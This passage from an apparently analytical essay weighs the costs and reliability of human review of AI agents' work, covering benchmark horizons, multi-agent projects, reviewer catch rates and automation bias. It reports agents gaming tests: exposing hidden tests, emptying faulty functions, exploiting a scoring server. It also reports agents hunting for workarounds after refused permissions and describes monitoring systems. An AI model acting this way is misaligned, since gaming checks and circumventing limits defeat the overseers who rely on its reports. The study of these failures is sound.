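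If an error costs $2,000, skipping review saves money only when the agent succeeds at least about 96 percent of the time. A logistic curve through the two Opus 4.5 figures, with task length on a logarithmic scale, reaches that rate only for tasks shorter than a minute and a half. On that curve, once an agent succeeds at a task half the time, the horizon would have to double almost eight more times before a firm should stop checking the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months, so this would take about two and a half years. If an error costs only $200, it would take little more than three months. These figures are rough because they extend one model's curve far beyond the data. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, which would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

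Not every failed run would do damage, since an agent may report that it is stuck or produce a program that plainly doesn't work. But METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They have clear instructions and automatic tests for success, and the people METR timed knew no more about the project than a new hire would. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

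Figures from real work show the same pattern. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents could complete unaided 46 percent of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such data as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. Benchmarks do seem to overstate the level of ability, but not necessarily the pace of improvement, since the same two figures were 23 and 13 percent in March.

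METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. In one task, Newsroom America reports, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful. Agents may therefore need checking for longest in work where quality is a matter of judgment, because checking is also hard to automate there.

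METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited flaws in the test environment to reveal hidden tests, and in one task extracted source code that detailed the expected answer. A firm that relied on automatic tests alone could have accepted this work as correct. METR has several people examine suspicious runs before it settles a score, so even its measurements of autonomous work depend on human review.

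### Rare losses, late errors and unknown catch rates

A firm that looks only at its average loss can overlook a small chance of disaster. Suppose one output in 10,000 causes a $5 million loss and the reviewer would catch 60 percent of such cases. Review then prevents an average of $300 in losses per output, six times its $50 cost. But a firm that releases 1,000 outputs a year has a 90 percent chance of having no disaster that year, and its records would then make review look like a waste of money. The firm would need about 30,000 outputs without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below one in 10,000.

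A company also can't lose more than it owns. If it is worth $500,000, the same review saves it only $30 per output, so it would rationally skip a check that a larger competitor would keep. Small, new firms may therefore be among the first to drop review, even where their mistakes are just as dangerous.

Benchmarks provide little information about these losses. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that very few of METR's tasks are punishing, so the results show how often an agent fails but not how badly. Patwardhan and colleagues say their cost estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. About 3 percent of the ratings of GPT-5's losing outputs were "catastrophic", a label that covered wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. These cases made up less than 2 percent of all its outputs. If reviewers caught 60 percent of them, that alone would justify the $86 review, provided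 each case cost about $8,000 or more.

Errors that surface late distort the comparison in a different way. With a 10 percent error rate, the agent's work costs $205 per output without review and $135 with it. If only a quarter of the losses appear in the first year, that year's recorded costs will be $55 without review and $75 with it. Skipping review will appear to save $20 per output when it actually costs the firm $70. Discounting future costs doesn't explain this, because at 10 percent a year a $2,000 loss two years away is still worth about $1,650 today. Managers may judge the decision before the losses arrive, or never trace the losses back to it.

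Software teams can often undo a bad change quickly, so many errors found late cause only small losses. But some errors are hard to notice. In METR's test of spending on AI research, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to have sped up the training of a small language model. The Decoder reports that careful checking showed their gains were random noise.

The catch rate is the number a firm is least likely to know. This doesn't matter if the error rate is 2 percent and each error loses $2,000, because even a perfect reviewer would prevent only $40 of losses per item, less than the $50 a review costs. With a 10 percent error rate, the same review saves money if the reviewer catches more than a quarter of the errors. A firm that assumes a catch rate of 60 percent when the true rate is 20 percent would lose money on review, and might be better off improving it than dropping it.

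A firm that stops reviewing also loses its main source of information about the error rate. It can keep some of that information by reviewing one output in 20 at random, which costs $2.50 per output. Over 10,000 outputs, a reviewer who catches 60 percent of errors would find about 30 if the error rate were 10 percent, and about six if it were 2 percent. But finding six errors could also mean that the error rate is 10 percent and the reviewer catches only 12 percent of them. The firm can tell these cases apart by planting known errors in the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

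## What running many copies of an agent gains

A firm with one useful agent can run a thousand copies of it within hours if it can pay for the computing power. It can't do that with a good employee. But a thousand copies produce a thousand times as much work to check, so the more copies the firm runs, the more human review holds it back.

Copies of an agent can divide one large job, attempt the same job many times, or serve many customers at once. These uses have different limits, and some need much more checking than others.

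### What copies offer that hired staff do not

*What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast essay by the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, makes a detailed case for copying. Patel thinks most people overlook the consequences of AI workers being software when they imagine the future of AI as one very clever assistant each. Firms struggle to find and train good engineers, but once an AI system has an engineer's skills, a firm can make as many copies as its computers can run. It can also copy a whole team that works well together. Patel is writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, and he is only "25% sure" that his account is roughly right.

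Today's agents already have some of these advantages. An agent that runs all week works 168 hours, about four times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. When a team finds a mistake, it can correct every copy by changing the instructions once. Patel imagines a central model that absorbs what all its copies have learned, but present systems mostly share lessons as text, through shared files and message boards.

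A simple formula shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a firm spends F on preparing an agent for some kind of work, by writing instructions and tests, and then c an hour on running it. If N copies each work h hours, the average cost per copy is

F/N + ch

With F at $50,000, c at $10 and h at 100 hours, a single copy costs $51,000, but a thousand copies cost $1,050 each. A person who costs $10,000 to recruit and train, and $60 an hour after that, would cost $16,000 for the same hours, however many people the firm hired. Agents are therefore cheaper if the firm runs four or more copies. This comparison overstates the cost of people a little, since a firm would normally keep them for the next job.

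Adding copies does not lower the $1,000 in running costs. Making an extra copy costs pennies, as Patel says, but running it costs as much as running the first. He accepts this when he calls computing power the limiting factor.

Patel also expects automated firms to become much larger. He relies on the economist Ronald Coase's theory that firms exist because finding suppliers, negotiating with them and checking that they deliver is costly. If copies can pass information to one another almost perfectly, in-house work becomes cheaper and firms should grow. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) also starts from Coase, but argues that agents make markets cheaper to use because they can search for suppliers, negotiate and write contracts. With both costs falling, we can't tell from Coase's theory whether firms will grow or shrink.

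Patel's claims about supervision are more doubtful. He thinks copies of a chief executive could run every team and review every pull request, without any of them having goals that conflict with the firm's. He concedes one large exception in a footnote, which is that the AI executives would know everything about the company while its shareholders would know no more than they do now. The people with the final say would then be poorly placed to use it. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history, the first corporations without human workers appear in 2032, keep human boards and are "mostly gimmicks", though automated management spreads quickly afterwards. Both accounts are speculative, and the experience of people who already run many agents is better evidence.

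### Dividing one job among many agents

Amdahl's law limits the gain from dividing a job. If one agent needs 100 hours and 10 of those must happen in sequence, no number of agents can finish in under 10. Coordination then adds time of its own. Suppose each agent adds six minutes of reading messages, waiting and combining results. With N agents, the job takes about

10 + 90/N + 0.1N hours

The time is shortest with 30 agents, at 16 hours, and rises to nearly 21 hours with 100. Fred Brooks similarly warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later.

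*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines the cost of coordination for agents that take turns, each adding a message to a shared history. Over T rounds, the cost is

C = |y₁| + |y₂| + … + |y_T| + T × c_sync

where |y_t| is the length of the message in round t and c_sync is the cost of synchronising the agents in each round. This counts every message once, but later agents have to read it as well. If ten agents each write 500 words in turn, they write 5,000 words between them and read 22,500, not counting the task itself.

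Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the task. According to *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), multi-agent systems improved steadily with team size on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, reaching 89 percent with five agents. The pattern was very different on tasks where agents had to keep acting and responding to the results, and there coordination costs and spreading errors mattered most. The paper attributes part of this difference to a "coordination tax". Team members have to compress what they know into messages, while a single agent can keep the whole situation in view. This counts against Patel's hope of near-perfect communication, at least for present agents.

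A fixed structure can reduce the overhead of adding agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) examines how each agent's efficiency and the amount of text the agents process change as more agents join a web development project. It finds that limiting which agents can interact keeps the overhead under control.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a job that divided unusually well among agents. Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, running about 64 agents at once at the peak.

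Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, which produced a written guide. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. In a typical step, one agent wrote or fixed code, two more looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the changed code but none of the first agent's reasoning. Half of the agents were therefore reviewing, so running more copies increased the amount of automated checking as well as the amount of code.

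Coordination failed within about two minutes of the full run because the agents shared a working directory, and some ran commands that shelved or erased the others' unfinished changes. Giving each agent its own copy of the project would have filled the disk, so Sumner settled on four copies with 16 agents each and had Claude change the instructions to ban the dangerous commands. Later, some agents made errors disappear by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner added a rule for the reviewing agents, and the problem stopped within a few hours. This shows how a lesson can reach every copy of an agent at once, although a person had to notice the problem first.

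At list prices the work cost about $165,000, which would be about $10 an hour per agent if all 64 had run for the full 11 days. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year, though nobody tried it, and he says the company would never have spent a year on it. Shahidi and colleagues expect much of the demand for agents to come from work like this that people would otherwise not attempt.

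Sumner did not read everything he merged. The change added more than a million lines, and reading them all within the 11 days would have meant reading about one line a second without sleeping. He read many passages beside the originals, watched the agents' output, and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real discrepancies. He relied mostly on Bun's existing tests, which make over a million individual checks and which he could reuse because they weren't written in Zig. Before merging, he confirmed that the tests were really running. By the three tests of replacement, agents had taken over most of the reading, but a person could still stop the work and was answerable for it.

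The port introduced 19 known regressions, or things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. One came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages but that Rust leaves out of the released version. The new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model, so he has an interest in the story. Willison independently checked part of Sumner's account and found signs of the new Bun in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

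The result may not carry over to other large projects. The agents had a working program to imitate, a compiler's list of about 16,000 errors to divide among themselves, and an existing test suite that defined success. Few firms could give 64 agents such a clear description of a new product.

### Trying the same job many times

Copies can also help with a job that doesn't divide. If an agent succeeds with probability q and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is

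1 − (1 − q)^n

If an agent succeeds 30 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97 percent. But the firm still has to find a correct attempt. If it picks one at random, its chance of success is 30 percent.

Suppose a checker accepts 90 percent of correct attempts but also 20 percent of wrong ones, and the firm uses one accepted attempt, chosen at random. The last column gives the chance that the firm gets a correct result.

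| Attempts | At least one is correct | The firm uses a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% |
| 3 | 66% | 52% |
| 5 | 83% | 61% |
| 10 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 66% |

After about ten attempts, more copies add almost nothing, because they produce convincing wrong answers as fast as correct ones. To get above 97 percent with many attempts, the checker would have to accept only about one wrong answer in 85. Repeated attempts therefore work best where checking takes little effort and is nearly certain, as when a computer verifies a mathematical proof. If a person spends ten minutes checking each attempt and stops at the first correct one, each success takes 33 minutes of reading on average.

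The attempts may also not be independent, since copies of a model share its blind spots. METR found that GPT-5 always failed on about a third of the tasks near its limit and always succeeded on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the rest, a single attempt would succeed 50 percent of the time overall. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a correct one, but ten attempts by GPT-5 would do so only 67 percent of the time, because more copies would not help on the tasks it always fails.

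### Anthropic's agent-run research project

Research often consists of trying many ideas and keeping the few that work, so it should suit agents that can be copied cheaply. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This problem is a small-scale version of people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

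The measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

(trained strong model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best possible score − weak teacher's score)

The best possible score is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60 percent and the best possible score is 80 percent, a method that scores 70 percent has recovered half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days. They used 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each could run its own experiments and read the others' findings on a shared forum. A single agent would have needed 33 days to work 800 hours, and it might not have made as much progress. Running many copies saved time without changing the hourly cost.

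In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that the agents did much worse when they all began with the same instructions. Although they still recovered nearly three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, they soon settled on the same few ideas. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point prevented this. But more detailed guidance was harmful. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents committed to full experiments before running quick tests of their assumptions.

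A server scored the agents' ideas to identify the good ones, and the agents found ways to exploit it. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and used the new score to tell whether the change was right. Others tried many random starting conditions and kept whichever happened to score best. On a coding task, where the strong model was supposed to learn to recognise correct programs, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these exploits, and new ones appeared after they tried to block the old ones. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified these entries.

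The best method also worked on new data, recovering 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding. The second-best recovered 75 percent in mathematics but made performance in coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they adapted the method poorly, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets.

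The conditions behind the 97 and 23 percent figures favored the agents. The researchers spent a week tuning known methods, while the agents had 800 hours to invent new ones and could submit unlimited attempts. Anthropic also chose the problem because it had a single objective score. Anthropic reports that in a later project with ten safety problems, agents closed 85 percent of the gap to perfect performance on deception, against 20 percent for human researchers, who had at most eight hours each.

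Anthropic suggests that agents may make up for weak judgment about which ideas are worth trying by trying many of them, which would make evaluation the bottleneck. The experiment fits this fairly well, since people still had to build the scoring and investigate the cheating. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. They expect verification to get harder if agents optimise only for results, because people may struggle to follow the ideas.

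### Serving many customers

Work for separate customers is the easiest to divide among copies of an agent. An agent answering one person's tax question doesn't need to coordinate with an agent answering another's, so doubling the number of agents doubles the number of questions they can answer.

Running many copies of one agent creates a serious risk of shared mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance of misreading a new tax rule. If a thousand human advisers each had that chance independently, about 20 of them would get it wrong, and their colleagues might notice. A thousand copies of the agent would either all get it right or, with a 2 percent chance, all get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the firm using copies risks a thousand errors at once.

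Some of the checking also moves to whoever receives the work. Shahidi and colleagues point to job applications, which now take so little time to write and submit that many firms report receiving several times more than in previous years, leaving employers with more to read.

### Why supervision does not scale with the agents

Suppose 1,000 agents each finish one task an hour, and a person takes ten minutes to review each result. That is 10,000 minutes of review an hour, enough to keep about 167 reviewers busy. If the agents run around the clock, the firm needs about 700 reviewers working 40-hour weeks.

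The number of reviewers needed per agent is the review time divided by the task time, here one to six. Adding agents doesn't change this ratio, but making them faster raises it. One agent working continuously would keep 24 experts busy reviewing its work at the speeds of GPT-5 and the expert assessors in OpenAI's GDPval study.

Longer tasks let each reviewer cover more agents if review doesn't take longer too. With eight-hour tasks and ten-minute reviews, 1,000 agents would need only 21 reviewers. But eight hours of work usually leaves more to examine than one hour does. At ten minutes a task, a firm with only ten reviewers can check 60 results an hour. That is 6 percent of the output of 1,000 agents working on hour-long tasks, and 0.2 percent of the output of 30,000.

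Anthropic already runs agents on that scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic's figures don't include the cost, but at the Bun port's rate of $10 an hour per agent, they would cost about $2.6 billion a year. Anthropic's actual cost may be much lower, since it doesn't pay its own list prices. Even so, few firms could afford to run that many agents.

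Research also doesn't speed up in proportion to the number of agents. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that if AI made the labour in AI research five times faster, the overall pace of progress would only double. This is a rough personal estimate, but some limit of this kind is likely, because experiments need computing power and take time to run however many agents are running.

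Anthropic supervises the agents mostly with other AI systems. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system examines transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the second system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. This implies that it examines 50 to 100 million a week, and that about one in every one to two million reaches a person this way.

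The staff who assign the work still supervise it, and Anthropic says Claude is not fully autonomous in any area of its research that it measured. The monitors are meant to catch dangerous behaviour, which is a real concern after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Ghaffary also mentions this incident in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A wrong result that looks harmless could pass through both systems, and an employee would then have to notice the error.

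## How well people catch AI errors

The 60 percent catch rate for reviewers in earlier sections was only an illustration. Nobody knows the typical rate for work by AI agents. Some researchers and security chiefs think people catch too few errors for human review to give much protection.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some stress that officials can overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people can't reliably do what these policies require, so the policies can make a faulty algorithm look safe without fixing it. He would require agencies to show evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it. His evidence came from older tools, such as risk scores for criminal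 defendants, not from AI agents.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion. Agreeing with it takes less effort than checking it, and the answer is usually right. After enough right answers, the reviewer starts to treat the AI's answer as evidence in itself and checks the work less closely.

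*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments in mammography and recruitment on how well people catch AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

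Experience helped people catch errors, but better AI may make people less likely to catch them. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI advice on job applications. Recruiters with higher-quality AI spent less time on each application and judged candidates less accurately than those with lower-quality AI. Both experiments predate today's agents.

Even an attentive reviewer finds it harder to spot something that rarely occurs. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images for particular objects. Participants missed 7 percent of the objects when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reading a contract is a different task, but a similar effect there would make review lose value faster than the agent's error rate falls. Suppose the error rate drops from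 10 percent to 1 percent and the catch rate from 60 percent to 40. Reviewers then catch 0.4 errors per hundred outputs instead of 6, so they have to read 15 times as much to find each one.

Some errors aren't visible in the material a reviewer receives. Someone who reads only the changed lines of a program can't tell from them that another team depends on the old behaviour.

Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. In OpenAI's GDPval study, an expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work. A reviewer with ten minutes has to go largely by how the work looks, and language models are good at producing work that looks right. In some jobs, any human check takes too long. Francis deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, argued in March 2026 that keeping a person in the loop makes many defences against attacks by AI agents too slow, according to IT Brew's *Will humans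 always be in the loop?* (2026). David Boda, security chief at the British lender Nationwide, said the same week that he wouldn't let an agent lead his defences today, though criminals' use of agents might change that.

### Approving every action an agent takes

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, thinks that having people approve each action is a poor standard for controlling agents. He told The Register in June 2026 that people do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares them to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less disciplined and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine calls this normalization of deviance, in which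 people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working.

Brandwine offers no measurements, and the published data are consistent with his argument but don't prove it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approved 93 percent of its permission requests. That rate doesn't measure how carefully they read the requests. If one request in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent, and someone who never read anything would approve them all. To calculate a catch rate, we would need to know how many requests were dangerous and how many of those the users refused.

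*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so a high approval rate does not show that reviewers trust the agent.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval, often called "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but anyone who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains. People report failures and not near misses, so these figures don't measure how many accidents the prompts prevented.

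Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Products preview the resulting changes mainly for file edits. Many let users permanently allow a type of action, which reduces fatigue but gradually widens what the agent can do unsupervised. The paper found only one approach that was claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, which was to interrupt the user only for risky actions. It found no product that did this, although Claude Code's automatic mode seems to follow a similar principle.

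Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it stayed within the intended limit. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on deleting and recreating a database and look for another way when they lack permission. He says it works much better to explain why the action is forbidden, for example because it would disrupt a live service.

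Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, the logs record whom it acted for, and whoever deployed it is responsible for any damage. By the three tests of replacement, this approach drops human review of each action but keeps a person answerable. Someone who expects to take the blame has a reason to restrict the agent beforehand, but being answerable doesn't help anyone notice an error once it happens.

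Amazon still relies on human review of finished work to catch some things its automated controls miss. After a series of outages, it required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted code changes, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI generated code*. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports Amazon's claim that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly. In that one, the company said, an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The new rule is compatible with Brandwine's view, because having an expert read a finished change once is very different from having someone approve hundreds of commands.

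### Whether code reviewers become less careful

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same decline in reviewers of finished code. Over about seven months of 2025, they followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by AI agents on GitHub. They divided each person's reviews into tenths, from earliest to latest. Approvals rose from 28 percent of reviews in the first tenth to 42 percent in the last, while comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

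The pull requests did not get smaller over this period, and reviewers did not become more lenient towards everyone. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 38 percent in January to 29 percent in June.

Approvals may instead have risen because the agents got better. All four main agents in the study received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, which would improve the code as they gained experience. Yu and colleagues favour habituation because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code needs fewer comments, so this pattern fits both explanations. The typical delay before a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5, probably because of longer queues rather than slower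 reading.

### When a reviewer makes good work worse

A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. The share of outputs that end up correct is

1 − e + ec − (1 − e)f

Review improves accuracy only if ec is greater than (1 − e)f, where e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects, and f is the share of good outputs the reviewer spoils. If the error rate is 10 percent, a reviewer who corrects 60 percent of errors can spoil up to 6.7 percent of good outputs before review does more harm than good. If the error rate is 2 percent, the limit is 1.2 percent. As an AI system improves, reviewers therefore have to be more selective about overruling it. This matters most where the reviewer has the last word. In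 code review, a mistaken objection often only wastes time, because the author can argue back.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which an AI system alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people using the AI 69 percent. People using the AI would score 69 percent if they corrected 30 percent of its errors but changed 17 percent of its right answers to wrong ones.

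To find out how common such losses are, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI. They had done the same in 2024 for mostly older kinds of AI. The experiments measured different things, so the researchers converted the results to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

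| | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 higher | 0.53 higher |
| People with AI, compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | 0.23 lower | 0.35 lower |

If results follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.35 standard deviations puts the average result from people working with AI at about the 36th percentile of results from people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that in the 2024 data, people tended to add more when they were better than the AI to begin with, and often reduced performance when the AI was better.

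Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer estimate come with a measurement of the AI working alone, and the results vary widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis also excludes work that hasn't been peer reviewed, so it probably contains little about models released in 2026.

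The experiments cover human-AI collaboration in general, and many don't involve checking finished work. A firm deciding whether to drop review needs to compare reviewed AI output with unreviewed AI output. If the AI is better than the reviewer, a combined result worse than the AI's alone counts against review. But if the reviewer is better, the reviewed work may be much better than the AI's output and still worse than what the reviewer could do alone.

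*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) examines why human-AI combinations fall short. Radiologists diagnosed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses. Confident AI predictions also improved them, but uncertain ones made them worse.

The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also failed to account for overlap in the evidence behind the two opinions. Suppose a patient has a 50 percent chance of having a disease, and a radiologist and an AI system each raise that to 80 percent after seeing the same X-ray. If their evidence were independent, the combined probability would be 94 percent, but if both relied on the same shadow, it would still be 80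 percent. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it was usually best to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. Their AI was an image classifier, much simpler than a current agent.

### Whether people hold back better models

If people keep bringing a model's work closer to their own standard, better models will stop improving the final result. An experiment in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) seems to show this. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results on a seven-point scale. For tasks that needed no outside tools, the experts also graded answers that models produced alone.

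On those tasks, people working alone averaged 3.52. When models worked alone, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them raised their grade by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6. But people working with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. That was higher than weak models scored alone (3.3 to 3.7) but well below the strongest models.

The averages don't establish Merali's conclusion that people actively degraded the output of the best models, because the models' own answers were separate attempts at the tasks. A participant who asked a vague question, or wanted help with only one paragraph, may never have seen a draft that would have earned a 6. Participants rated their use of the AI at 3.59 out of 5 on average, so some probably wrote much of the work themselves. They also earned a bonus for any grade of 5 or above, so they had no financial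 reason to aim for a 6.

The flat line, which is based on 167 pieces of work, is also uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 0.33 points per tenfold increase in computing power to a gain of 0.27. People's work may therefore have improved a little with better models, though probably much less than the models' own answers did.

People don't always cancel out the gains from a better model. In an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, Merali (2024) found that a tenfold increase in computing power raised the translators' grades by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale and made them 12 percent faster. Translators may recognise a good translation more easily than consultants recognise a good report, or they may change less of the model's output.

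In both experiments, participants used a chatbot to produce their own work, whereas someone reviewing an agent's work usually receives a finished piece and decides whether to accept it. The 2025 tasks also took less than an hour, and the chatbots had few of the tools that agents use. The 2025 experiment is a good reason to doubt that human editing always adds value, but it provides little evidence of how many of an agent's errors a reviewer would catch.

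### Where human review works better

People can still review AI work well if they bring something the AI lacks, which is often information. The radiologists had patient histories that the AI had never seen, and a senior engineer at Amazon might know that a wiki page is out of date. A reviewer who sees only what the agent saw has much less to add.

Reviewers also catch more errors if their mistakes differ from the machine's. If an agent gets 10 percent of its outputs wrong and a reviewer independently misses 40 percent of those errors, 4 percent of outputs go out wrong. If half of the agent's errors come from a belief that the reviewer shares, and the reviewer misses all of those and 40 percent of the rest, 7 percent go out wrong. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that people and AI systems may make correlated errors because they rely on the same literature, data and conventional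 assumptions.

None of this helps much unless reviewers have enough time to read and can refuse to approve work without being penalised. Reviewers who rarely do the work unaided may also lose the skill to judge it.

Dividing the work between people and AI has the best evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results, relative to both people alone and the better of person or AI alone, in experiments where the two handled different parts of a task. This comparison between experiments was exploratory, so the division of labour may not have caused the improvement.

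A randomised trial in Sweden gives stronger evidence for one field, breast cancer screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported it in *Screening Performance and Characteristics of Breast Cancer Detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence Trial* (2025). Two radiologists normally read every scan there. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and scored each scan for risk, then sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. Among about 106,000 women, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand, against 5.0 without it, and radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. The trial measured how well people and software found cancer together, which isn't quite the same as how well people caught the software's mistakes. But it shows that concentrating human attention on risky cases can save work without reducing the number of cancers found.

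Another method is to make reviewers think before they see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with 199 people. Some had to make their own decision first, while others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. These designs reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions more than adding an explanation did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but this may only mean that explanations help people use good advice.

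Whether the reviewer decides before seeing the AI's decision also matters when a firm is judging if it still needs a reviewer. Randall Degges of the security company Snyk told IT Brew that firms should log an AI system's decisions and have a person say whether they would have made the same ones. As agreement approaches 100 percent, he says, engineers become confident enough to remove the person. Automation bias will raise the agreement rate if the person sees the AI's decision first, so the rate is more accurate when the person decides independently, although it still counts shared mistakes as successes.

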